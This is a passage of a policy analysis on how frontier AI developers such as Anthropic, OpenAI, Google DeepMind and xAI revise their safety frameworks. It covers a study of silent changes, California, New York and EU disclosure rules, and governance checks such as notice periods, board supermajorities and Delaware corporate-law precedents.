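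In the announcement, Anthropic credited the old policy with making it build better defences against weapons-related misuse, which it needed before it could launch, and with encouraging other developers to publish frameworks. It did not concede that red lines had failed. Many critics found its reasons for the change weak, but the change was deliberate and Anthropic defended it at length, so a rule that required only reasons and publication would not have stopped it.

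### Four revisions in nineteen weeks

Anthropic then revised the new policy four times by 8 July 2026. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified the phrase "compress two years of progress into one" in the AI research threshold. Readers had noticed that it could mean either that AI doubled the rate at which AI systems improve or only that it doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the rate of improvement. If AI tools let every researcher do twice as much, but progress sped up by only 40% because researchers were waiting for computing power, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold on the productivity reading but not under version 3.1.

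Anthropic wrote on its policy page that neither of the two main edits significantly changed the substance. In the changelog it used similar language overall, but acknowledged that the edit to the threshold involved some substantive changes to better reflect what it had intended. Anthropic may well have intended this meaning from the start. Still, the developer decides what counts as a clarification, so if an amendment procedure had applied only to loosening, Anthropic would have decided whether it covered these edits.

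Version 3.2 took effect later in April, 27 days after the previous version, and tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over outside reviews. Version 3.3 followed 27 days later and revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said the new threshold better tracked the threat it was worried about.

The July revision, version 3.4, both tightened and loosened Anthropic's commitments. It required Anthropic to disclose, in general terms, when it removes material from a public Risk Report. But Anthropic also replaced its promise to share unredacted reports with all staff who have regular security clearance with a promise to share them with at least 200 employees. The others still receive versions with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company, which is plausible.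 In version 3.0, however, it had said that employees who read the full reports could object if the public version left out too much, and fewer employees can now do so.

The July version also narrowed the AI research threshold, a red line that Anthropic has now changed in five of its eight revisions. Anthropic added the threshold in version 2.0, split it in 2.1, reduced it to a single level in 3.0, and redefined it in 3.1 and 3.4. A rule that slowed every amendment would have slowed adding this red line as well as changing it later.

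### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. Version 2 reduced the capability levels to two, High and Critical, and linked each to a specific duty. It also introduced OpenAI's competitor clause and Safeguards Reports, which explain how the company will protect a model that has crossed a threshold.

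The same revision narrowed what the framework covers. OpenAI moved persuasion, such as the use of AI for political influence, to its other policies. It put nuclear and radiological risks, autonomous replication and models that undermine their own safeguards into new "research categories", for areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. OpenAI announced these changes, but even announced changes can escape notice. In August 2026, sixteen months later, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed harmful persuasion among the framework's high-risk areas.

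In the beta, OpenAI committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study of how frameworks change, reports that only a discretionary clause on third-party testing remains of this commitment in version 2. The change is not in OpenAI's published list of twelve.

In August 2026, OpenAI promised to rewrite its Preparedness Framework again. It presented its new safety measures as part of a wider tightening, not solely a response to the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 framework on 1 September, when it classified Astra as Critical.

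Google DeepMind removed a number from its red line for AI research. The threshold had been progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and it became "substantially accelerating from historical rates". When DeepMind announced the revision, it said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

The 2x figure was only an example, but readers could measure progress against it. If progress had reached 1.9 times the old rate, DeepMind would have had to explain why that wasn't enough. Under the new wording, "substantially" could mean 1.3 times or three times, and the comparison period is vague too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) could challenge Anthropic's conclusion about its own threshold partly because Anthropic had committed to a factor of two. Removing a number makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer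 has crossed a threshold, even if it doesn't raise the threshold.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They also examined revisions, including those by Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and concluded that some commitments seemed to have weakened without clear justification. They note that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening if a developer publishes neither a changelog nor its reasons. This is a particular problem with xAI, which gave no public account of any of its four revisions between February 2025 and June 2026.

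### How much of the change a reader can see

Zhu collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the changelog, announcement or marked-up comparison that came with each revision. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions. For twelve pairs of consecutive versions, he traced 710 commitments to see whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added each one. He counted a commitment as relocated if it survived only in a separate document or a non-binding section.

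He counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer must disclose, or what happens as a consequence. For instance, dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" would count, but dropping one from a list that begins with "for example" would not.

Zhu then asked what somebody who read only the developer's account would learn. If they would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction, the change was announced. If the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without its direction or substance, the change was partially announced. If they would learn neither, it was silent. He calculated two rates:

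- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Zhu found 86 material changes in Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. Anthropic had announced 28 of them, partially announced 31, and left 27 unannounced. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which counts the partially announced ones, is therefore 67% (58 of 86), and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent ones, is 31% (27 of 86). In one of the silent changes, Anthropic stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that may require stronger safeguards than its baseline. In another, it moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document without telling readers of its announcement where they had gone.

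| Revision | Developer's account | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 47 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 30 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 17 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
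| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft first version to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 9 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 11 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI draft to February 2025 | None | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| xAI February to August 2025 | None | 34 | 17 | – | – |
| xAI August to December 2025 | None | 9 | 1 | – | – |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | None | 44 | 24 | – | – |

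Across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, 64% of material changes were silent on the strict measure and 30% on the lenient one. The strict measure counts a change as silent if the developer mentioned it only in general terms, such as by saying that it had made its requirements less prescriptive, and the lenient one does not. Splitting one commitment into three would inflate the count, so Zhu repeated the calculation with whole sections of each document instead of individual commitments. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient one to 20%.

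A board or trust with a right of consent can refuse only the changes it knows about. Judging by these figures, it would often miss changes if it relied on the developer's summary.

More detailed lists of changes probably help. The strict rate tended to be lower when a developer published more separate items, and the length of the account mattered less, but eight revisions are too few to be confident. Marked-up comparisons, which only Anthropic published, show every textual change. Zhu checked the one for version 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes, two of which would otherwise have been silent on the strict measure. But a marked-up comparison doesn't show which changes matter, and it doesn't always make clear whether a change is a tightening. Developers also sometimes replace a file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, two of them material.

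Developers mostly loosened the commitments they already had. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, including the xAI revisions, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. Counting the 173 new commitments as changes lowers the share to just under half. The lower figure isn't a better measure, because a new clause can also be a loosening, as a new competitor clause would be. But saying that three quarters of changes were weakenings would still overstate the result.

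Weakenings were also silent more often than strengthenings (70% compared with 52% on the strict measure). The same pattern appeared within seven of the eight revisions that came with an account, all except Anthropic's version 2.0. Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations. One is that the people who write a changelog may record what they meant to change and overlook the rest, but this wouldn't explain why loosening in particular goes unmentioned. The other is that organisations may describe what they have added more readily than what they have given up.

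Zhu doesn't infer a motive from what changelogs leave out, since their writers may just be enthusiastic about the new measures. He also had no comparable figures from other industries to show whether 64% is unusually high.

The coding has weaknesses too. A model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first pass, and Zhu, who had devised the rules and whose hypothesis was being tested, settled the disputed cases. He repeated the coding several times with Claude models, including two that weren't used for the first pass, but no other person coded the changes independently. Using Anthropic's models to judge Anthropic and its rivals is also a little awkward, although the checks suggest that the general pattern doesn't depend on which Claude model is used. In a sample of fifty commitments, the strict rate was 52% and 55% with the two other models, against 58% under Zhu's final coding.

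The models' ratings differed mainly on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partially. That distinction affects the strict rate of 64% but not the lenient rate, so the finding that developers leave about 30% of material changes out of their accounts altogether is more reliable than the strict rate.

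## Notice periods and duties to publish changes

A developer can tell the public about a change to its red lines before or after the change takes effect. Advance notice lets people object while the developer can still drop the change. Employees might protest, a large customer might ask difficult questions, or trustees might start looking for new directors. If the developer announces the change afterwards, people can only criticise a decision that is already in force, and the developer may already have released a model under the new terms.

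A notice period requires a developer to announce a change and then wait a minimum time before it takes effect. A duty to publish only requires the new text to appear at some point. Neither lets an outsider refuse a change. Anthropic promises to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, which amounts to a notice period of zero days.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

Lawmakers have so far chosen to require developers to publish changes. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

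Suppose a company loosens a threshold on 1 March, releases a model under the new version on 2 March, and publishes the new text on 31 March. It has met the deadline, and nobody outside the company had a chance to object. Two other duties make this riskier for the company. By the day it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to follow its framework, and a careful reader might notice that the summary didn't match the framework online. It also must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance, and leaving the old framework up as if it still applied might count as one.

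California's law places few limits on what a change can contain. A framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines its thresholds and how it updates the framework, so a developer that deleted every mention of thresholds would break the law. But a developer could make every threshold ten times looser without breaking it, as long as it gave a reason, because the law sets no standard for the reason. Developers can redact the published text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must generally describe what they removed and why.

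New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies the 30-day rule almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text, in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), is slightly more demanding than California's because developers must describe their practices "in detail". It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services add reporting and publication requirements. The office could probably require a fuller account of each change, but probably not a waiting period.

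The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage serious risks, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, among others, wrote its chapter on safety and security. Developers can follow the Code or show compliance by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

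A developer that signs the Code must attach a changelog to every update, describing how and why the framework changed. It must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming the update. The office therefore sees a change much sooner than California's deadline requires, but the public may see less of it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, provides for publishing summaries only "as necessary".

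Signatories must also assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that their models' risks are unacceptable. In the assessment, the company must consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next year, and list any times it broke its own framework, with the reasons.

The Code limits the content of changes by requiring a framework to remain "at least state-of-the-art" after an update. A signatory would find it hard to justify dropping a safeguard that every other leading developer still used. But the state of the art depends partly on what those developers do, so the limit probably gives less protection if they all loosen their frameworks at about the same time.

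Signatories must also have confirmed their framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. This is the closest any of the three texts comes to a waiting period, but the Code lists it under the rules for creating a framework and doesn't repeat it for updates.

### What it costs to break one's own framework

In California, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those limits were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's Attorney General also enforces its law, which gives private parties no right to sue.

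These sums are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum either law covers, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine would be less than a day's revenue. Penalties could add up if a court counted one episode as many violations, but neither statute has a rule for counting them.

The Code sets no separate fine for a developer that breaks its own framework. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The Commission could treat a broken framework as evidence that a developer was not managing its risks as the Act requires. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

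| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a change | None | None | None for updates |
| Duty after a change | Publish new text and justification within 30 days | Publish new text and justification within 30 days | Give the AI Office the new text within five business days, with a changelog |
| Limit on content | Must cover ten subjects | Must cover ten subjects, in detail | Must stay state of the art |
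| Fine for breaking one's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None of its own; AI Act fines may apply |

The two state laws penalize a company for breaking its current framework. A company that expects to miss a commitment can avoid the penalty by amending the commitment first and publishing a justification within 30 days. This makes rewriting a red line cheaper than breaking it, and may encourage developers to write commitments too vague to break. Without these laws, though, breaking a framework would carry no specific penalty.

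It also isn't settled which documents the state laws cover. If they cover only Anthropic's separate compliance framework, for example, the company could change a red line in its RSP without triggering the 30-day duty. But California defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General could argue that the RSP qualifies.

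SB 53 requires a developer to publish a modified framework but doesn't require it to keep earlier versions available. Zhu found that the changelog for Anthropic's compliance framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that the three earlier texts are no longer on the site that hosts the framework. Readers therefore can't check the changes Anthropic reports.

### How much a delay would help

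A notice period could stop a change that a company wants only because it is under temporary pressure. Suppose a company announces a loosening on the day the pressure starts, and will withdraw it if the pressure ends before the notice period. If the pressure lasts *T* days on average and has the same chance of ending each day, that chance is about 1/*T*. The chance that the pressure lasts through a notice period of *d* days is about (1 − 1/*T*)^*d*, which is close to exp(−*d*/*T*) when *T* is large.

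The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how long such pressure lasts.

| Average length of pressure | 30 days' notice | 90 days' notice | 180 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 22% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 60 days | 61% | 22% | 5% |
| 365 days | 92% | 78% | 61% |
| Permanent | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If pressure to change a red line lasts 60 days on average, a month's notice would still let most changes through, and six months' notice would stop nearly all of them. If the pressure lasts a year on average, it would take about three years' notice to cut the share of changes that get through to 5%. Permanent pressure outlasts any notice period, so notice only postpones the change.

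Temporary and permanent pressure are probably both common in AI. A launch date or a funding round passes, but competition among developers has gone on for years. If a share *q* of cases involve permanent pressure, the chance that a change goes through becomes *q* + (1 − *q*) × exp(−*d*/*T*). If *q* is 40% and *T* is 60 days, 43% of changes would still go through after 180 days' notice, and no notice period could bring the figure below 40%.

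One advantage of a delay is that good reasons for a change tend to survive it. If new tests show that a feared ability is harmless, they will still show it in three months. The wait may be a considerable burden on the company, but it doesn't weaken the case for the change. However, a delay doesn't screen out permanent commercial reasons, which will also still be there at the end.

The model probably overstates the benefits of notice periods in some ways. It assumes that the company gives notice only once the pressure begins, but a company could announce a loosening months before a planned launch so that it takes effect in time. That would at least expose the change to criticism early, whereas Anthropic changed its insider-theft standard eight days before it released an AI model. The model also assumes that the company reconsiders. If a change takes effect automatically at the end of the period,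 directors who have lost their enthusiasm for it may let it through because withdrawing it would be embarrassing.

A notice period also has to cover changes to the notice rule itself. Otherwise, a board could delete the rule without notice and loosen a red line the same day.

### Constitutions that make lawmakers vote twice

Sweden's constitution prevents automatic change by combining a delay with a second decision. Its Instrument of Government has long required parliament to pass an amendment twice, in identical words, with a general election in between. The proposal must normally be introduced in parliament at least nine months before the election. An ordinary majority, rather than a supermajority, has traditionally been enough for both votes.

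Italy requires each chamber of parliament to vote on an amendment twice, at least three months apart, but does not require an election between the votes. An AI developer could easily copy this by requiring two board votes 90 days apart and adopting the change only if both pass. Directors would then have to approve the looser red line again after the launch or funding round that prompted it, and any who had doubts could vote no.

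Sweden's election is harder to copy because it lets the people whom the constitution protects replace the lawmakers before the second vote, and the public has no vote at an AI company. A company could require an annual meeting between the two board votes, but at most companies shareholders would vote at that meeting, and they may be the ones pressing for the change. At Anthropic, where the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board, an election between the two votes might be a stronger check.

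### Emergency exceptions

Any rule that imposes a waiting period needs a way to handle emergencies. Most AI emergencies call for tightening red lines, as the Hugging Face break-in did, but some could conceivably call for loosening them urgently. During a large cyberattack, for example, a government might need access to abilities that a developer normally restricts.

An emergency exception weakens a notice period because the company usually decides what counts as an emergency, and it will feel the most urgency when it is under the most pressure. In the model, the exception has the same effect as permanent pressure. Suppose that pressure lasts 60 days on average and a company can describe half of its changes as emergencies. A 90-day notice period then lets through 61% of changes, about the same as a 30-day period with no exception.

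Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, federal agencies must generally publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, but they can skip the wait for "good cause" if they publish their reasons. Agencies often use this exception, though courts can strike down a rule if the reasons are poor. Nobody reviews an AI developer's claim that an emergency justifies changing its red lines without notice.

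Some constitutions allow the delay before an amendment to be skipped, but make this harder than following the ordinary procedure. Finland normally delays a constitutional amendment until after an election, but parliament can declare the amendment urgent by a five-sixths majority and then pass it at once by two thirds. Sweden's parliamentary committee on the constitution can waive the nine-month interval, also by five sixths. Because the threshold is so high, the opposition usually has to agree that the matter is urgent. A company board seldom has an opposition, so a developer that wanted a similar check would have to give someone outside management a say in declaring the emergency.

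An exception can also widen over time, as Anthropic's competitor clause did in version 2.0 of its policy. If a developer can broaden the exception by ordinary amendment, the notice period gives very little protection.

### A duty to list every change

Notice and publication requirements both depend on readers being able to tell what changed. Zhu argues that the existing laws require the wrong document. A justification explains why a framework changed, and a company can write one about a whole revision without identifying the commitments it weakened. The EU's changelog requirement comes closer, but a company could satisfy it with a general line about a whole group of commitments. He found that silent changes were no less common in revisions made after SB 53 took effect, though he had too few revisions to draw conclusions about the law's influence.

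He proposes an "enumeration duty," under which developers would list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The table shows how a few past changes might have looked in such a list.

| Commitment | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Anthropic keeps a list | Removed | Loosening |
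| Anthropic: access to unredacted Risk Reports | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees | Loosening |
| Google DeepMind: AI research threshold | "Substantially accelerating", with a doubling as an example | "Substantially accelerating", with no number | Disputable |

A list of changes is easier to enforce than a justification, because anyone with the old and new texts can find a missing entry, while it's hard to prove that a company's stated reasons are false. If SB 53 required such a list, a developer that left out a material change would have failed to publish a compliant document, which already carries a fine of up to $1 million.

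The duty would be hardest to apply to the change in the last row of the table, because the developer would fill in the column and Google DeepMind could have called its change a clarification. Zhu codes a change that moves in both directions as a weakening, and a law could adopt the same default. The law could also treat the removal of a number as a loosening unless the developer shows otherwise.

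Developers would also decide which changes are material. SB 53 doesn't define a material modification, and it applies the term to the framework as a whole, so a company might make a series of small changes without judging any of them material. A duty that applied to each commitment would leave less room for this.

Zhu suggests that a marked-up comparison would mechanically satisfy the duty to publish changes. That seems too lenient, because a developer could mark hundreds of edits and leave readers to work out which ones mattered. It would be better to require a list of the important changes as well, and readers could use the comparison to check that the list was complete.

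Producing a list of changes should take little work. Even for a rewrite as large as Anthropic's of February 2026, the list would fill only a few pages, and the people who draft a revision already have both versions. The list would also help outside auditors, because an auditor who works only from the current framework will miss any commitment that was removed without notice.

A list of the changes would be most useful at the start of a notice period. Without one, people with 30 days to object to a rewrite of that size would spend much of the time looking for what changed.

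## Approval by boards, trusts and supermajorities

A company can go ahead with a change once the notice period ends, however long it is, but an approval requirement gives someone the power to refuse. Most frameworks already require a board vote or a decision by executives. A company can go further by also requiring approval from a trust or committee, or by requiring a supermajority.

### Consultation, consent and veto

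A body that must be consulted, as Anthropic's trustees must be on policy changes, can try to persuade the company but cannot block a change. Its influence depends largely on how the company consults it. If a trust receives the full draft 30 days ahead, and the company must publish the trust's advice alongside the new policy, directors who overrule the trust will have to justify the decision to staff and customers who have read its reasons. A phone call on the afternoon of the vote would also count as consultation, but it would give the trust little time to respond.

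A separate body can hold a veto with a deadline instead of a right of consent, so that a change takes effect unless the body objects in time. The two arrangements give different results when the body does nothing, which may well happen because trustees and outside directors usually have other jobs. If a trust of five splits two against two while one member is away, the old red line stays under a consent rule, but the new one takes effect under a veto with a deadline.

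The source of a right of consent also matters. Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a board can give a committee nearly all its powers, and it could resolve never to loosen a red line without the committee's agreement. But the board could cancel that resolution like any other, so the committee's right would last only as long as most of the board wanted it to.

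A company's charter, the founding document filed with the state, can also give some directors more votes than others. For example, it could give a safety director six votes on framework changes and each of the six other directors one. The others would hold only half of the twelve votes, so they couldn't pass a change without the safety director. This gives the safety director more power than a veto would, which has a drawback: the safety director could loosen a red line with the support of just one colleague.

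### When another approver makes a difference

Suppose executives propose a mistaken loosening of a red line, and the board has a 30% chance of refusing it. The company then also requires approval from a trust, which has the same 30% chance of refusing. If the two bodies judge independently, the chance that at least one refuses rises to 51%, because both approve the mistake 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. If the trust refuses only when the board would have refused, the chance stays at 30%.

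Trustees and directors judge differently mostly because their interests and information differ. A trustee who owns no shares doesn't profit from a launch, and so may refuse one that a director with stock options would approve. But a disinterested trustee who knows only what the executives choose to report will often reach the executives' conclusion. Anthropic promises to brief its trustees regularly on matters related to its Risk Reports, such as model training and safeguards. It makes no equivalent promise about the evidence behind a proposed policy change, although the trustees could presumably ask for it.

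An approver can be well informed but have the wrong interests. A head of product knows more about a model than most directors do, but would be a poor judge of whether to delay its launch. Interests that differ from the proposer's can also be unhelpful. A trustee who is blamed for every accident but gets no credit for useful products might refuse sensible changes. If a change needs approval from two bodies, and each independently refuses 10% of good changes, 19% of good changes will fail.

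### Seven directors and a threshold

A supermajority rule, such as five votes out of seven, makes red lines harder to revise and requires no new decision-makers. Its effect depends on how much the directors tend to vote together.

If each director on a board of seven independently favours loosening a particular red line with probability 0.6, the number of votes in favour follows a binomial distribution. The chance that the change passes is then 71% if it needs four votes, 42% if it needs five and 16% if it needs six.

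Directors of the same company seldom decide so independently, because they read the same papers, hear the same presentation from the chief executive and face the same investors. Suppose that all seven vote together half the time, in favour with probability 0.6, and vote independently as before the other half. The chance that the change gets the required five votes is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 42% = 51%.

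| Votes needed | Directors independent | All vote together half the time | Independent, but pressure raises each probability to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of seven | 71% | 66% | Over 99% |
| Five of seven | 42% | 51% | 97% |
| Six of seven | 16% | 38% | 85% |

When directors tend to vote together, a change is slightly less likely to pass if it needs four votes, because the whole board sometimes votes no. If it needs six, it is more than twice as likely to pass. If the directors always voted together, the change would pass 60% of the time at every threshold, so a supermajority rule would make it no harder to pass than a simple majority rule.

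In the last column, the directors still vote independently, but something they all care about, such as a rival's launch or a failing funding round, has made each of them much keener on the change. Even a six-vote threshold then stops only about one change in seven. The threshold helps least under this kind of pressure, which is presumably what a company adopts it to resist.

A supermajority threshold also offers less protection when the same person appoints the directors, because they are more likely to agree with each other. If the appointer can also remove directors, they can replace those who object. On a board of seven where six must approve loosening a red line and five favour it, the appointer needs to replace only one of the two objectors. So a company that wants more protection may do better to give a right of consent to one director appointed by someone else than to raise the threshold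 from five to six.

The calculation also assumes that everyone attends. Under Delaware's default rules, more than half of the directors must be present for the board to act, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can change a policy. The board can also act in writing without meeting, but only if every director agrees, so one doubtful director can at least force a meeting.

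### Why a supermajority has to protect itself

A supermajority clause, like a notice rule, gives little protection if the board can delete it by a simple majority. If a safety framework requires five of seven directors to approve any loosening, four directors could vote to remove that requirement and then loosen the red line.

Delaware law closes this loophole for charters. If a charter requires a larger vote of directors or shareholders than the law does, the company can change that requirement only by the same larger vote, according to the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*. If the five-vote rule were in the charter, removing it would require the support of five directors and, normally, shareholder approval.

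Under the Delaware Code, a majority of the directors present can make a board decision unless the charter or the bylaws require more. Bylaws are a company's internal rules of procedure, and they rank below the charter but above ordinary policies. A supermajority requirement that appears only in a safety framework would therefore probably not bind the board legally. The board might still honour it, and breaking it would be embarrassing, but a majority of the directors present could repeal it.

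Putting the clause in the bylaws would make it binding, but the self-protecting rule covers only charter provisions, and at many companies the board can amend the bylaws itself. So the company would have to state that changing the bylaw also takes five votes. Some supermajority requirements can't be set in the bylaws alone. *Frechter v. Zier* (2017), by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, reports that the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main court for company disputes, struck down a bylaw requiring two thirds of the voting stock to remove a director. Delaware law ordinarily lets a simple majority of shareholders do that. A developer couldn't use such a bylaw to protect the directors who guard its red lines from removal.

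Even a supermajority requirement in the charter covers only the decisions it describes. The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, required two thirds of the voting power to amend some of its articles. In 2024 the board proposed converting the company into a Nevada corporation, which takes only a simple majority under Delaware law. The chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes, so, as Vice Chancellor Fioravanti observed, approval was almost certain. Under a two-thirds rule, he would have needed about a third of the remaining votes.

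A shareholder argued that the move amounted to amending the charter. *Chancery Interprets Charter and DGCL to Allow Reincorporation in Nevada* (2024) explains that the court disagreed because of a Delaware doctrine called independent legal significance. Under it, a company that properly follows one procedure in the statute doesn't also have to meet the requirements of another procedure that would have led to much the same result. A developer that entrenched a red line in its charter would need to extend the supermajority requirement to mergers and moves to other states. Otherwise, a simple majority could use a merger or move to replace the charter with one that lacks the red line.

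### Two approvals when the proposer has a conflict

Company law has a well-developed model for decisions in which the most powerful person also has the most to gain. In June 2011 the financier Ronald Perelman's holding company, MacAndrews & Forbes, owned 43.4% of M&F Worldwide and offered to buy the remaining shares for $24 each, compared with a last closing price of $16.96. Perelman chaired M&F Worldwide, but as the buyer he stood to gain from a low price.

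MacAndrews & Forbes said in its offer letter that it would go ahead only if a committee of independent directors approved and the holders of most of the shares it didn't own voted in favour. It could not waive the vote requirement. The committee could hire its own advisers and reject the offer, and the board resolved not to approve the deal without the committee's support. One member left the committee the day after joining because he had business ties that might raise questions about his independence, even though he met the stock exchange's test. The holders of 65.4% of the minority shares voted in favour.

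Some shareholders sued anyway. Delaware courts normally reviewed such deals under the entire fairness standard, which required the buyer to prove that the deal was fair to the other shareholders. A buyer that had used one of the two protections could shift the burden of proof to the people suing, but the court would still review the deal's fairness. In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide Corp*, Justice Randy Holland (2014) ruled for the Delaware Supreme Court that if a buyer used both from the start, courts would apply the far more lenient business judgment standard, under which judges defer to the decision.

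The timing mattered to the court because a buyer who accepts both conditions at the outset knows that it can't bypass the committee. It also can't hold back the shareholder vote and offer it late in the negotiations in place of a better price. A strong vote does not make up for a weak committee, since the court required each protection to be "effective singly" (quoted in Brady 2014).

The shareholders who sued doubted both protections, arguing that directors can be too timid to refuse a controlling owner and that short-term traders will vote for almost any offer above the market price. The court thought that timid directors were rare, and that investors who vote for a premium are still voting freely. Similar doubts apply to anyone who approves changes to red lines. A trust that has never refused a request may have received only reasonable ones, or it may be timid, and outsiders would find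 it hard to tell which.

Delaware has since made the model stricter and then looser. In April 2024 its Supreme Court ruled, in a case about the dating-app company Match Group, that courts would defer only to deals with both approvals whenever a controlling owner stood on both sides and gained something the other owners didn't. Dechert's *In Long-Awaited Match Decision, Delaware Supreme Court Expands MFW Requirements* (2024) adds that every member of the committee had to be independent. According to Vinson & Elkins' *Delaware Supreme Court Holds MFW Requires Entirely Independent Committee*, the Supreme Court reversed a lower court that had accepted a three-person committee with one member who wasn't independent.

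Delaware's legislature relaxed these rules in 2025 through SB 21. DeSantis explains in *Major Revision of Delaware General Corporation Law Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court* that buying out the minority entirely still takes both approvals, but one is enough for most other deals with a controlling owner. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the change on 27 February 2026, and companies that follow the new rules are now protected from damages, according to a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

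The amended Delaware Code also makes it easier for directors to count as independent. If the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, courts presume that the director is disinterested, and only "substantial and particularized facts" can overturn that presumption. The M&F Worldwide director who stepped down might well have benefited from it. Nomination by the interested party isn't by itself evidence that a director isn't disinterested either, although being appointed by the same party is one of the main reasons to expect directors to vote alike.

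A developer could borrow from the M&F Worldwide deal by committing to two approvals before it considers loosening any particular red line, and by giving each approver its own advisers and the power to refuse. Asking a trust to approve a change a week before a launch would be like adding the shareholder vote at the end of the negotiations.

But corporate law's test for independence doesn't suit red lines well. Under Delaware law, a benefit disqualifies a director only if shareholders generally don't share it. Suppose a looser red line lets a company launch early, and a director's shares gain $10 million. The director would ordinarily still count as disinterested, because every other shareholder gained in proportion. The test is meant to stop one shareholder from cheating the others. When a company loosens a red line, all the shareholders may gain while the public bears the risk, so a vote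 of disinterested shareholders would protect shareholders but not the public.

A closer equivalent would be two bodies without a financial stake, such as a trust and a panel of outside experts, appointed by different people. Neither would represent the public as minority shareholders represent themselves, since nobody outside the company would have elected them. A developer would also have less reason to accept this than Perelman had. He got a much better chance of winning in court, whereas a developer that submits a loosening of its red lines to two independent bodies gains little except perhaps being trusted more.

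### The case against supermajorities

*Counting the Many*, by the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg, traces the history of supermajority rules and argues that they produce biased judgments. These rules began as an alternative to unanimity and so made decisions easier, but today people mostly use them to make decisions harder than a majority vote would. The book opens with everyday examples, including the rules of residential communities and school boards that need a supermajority to drop a recently adopted textbook.

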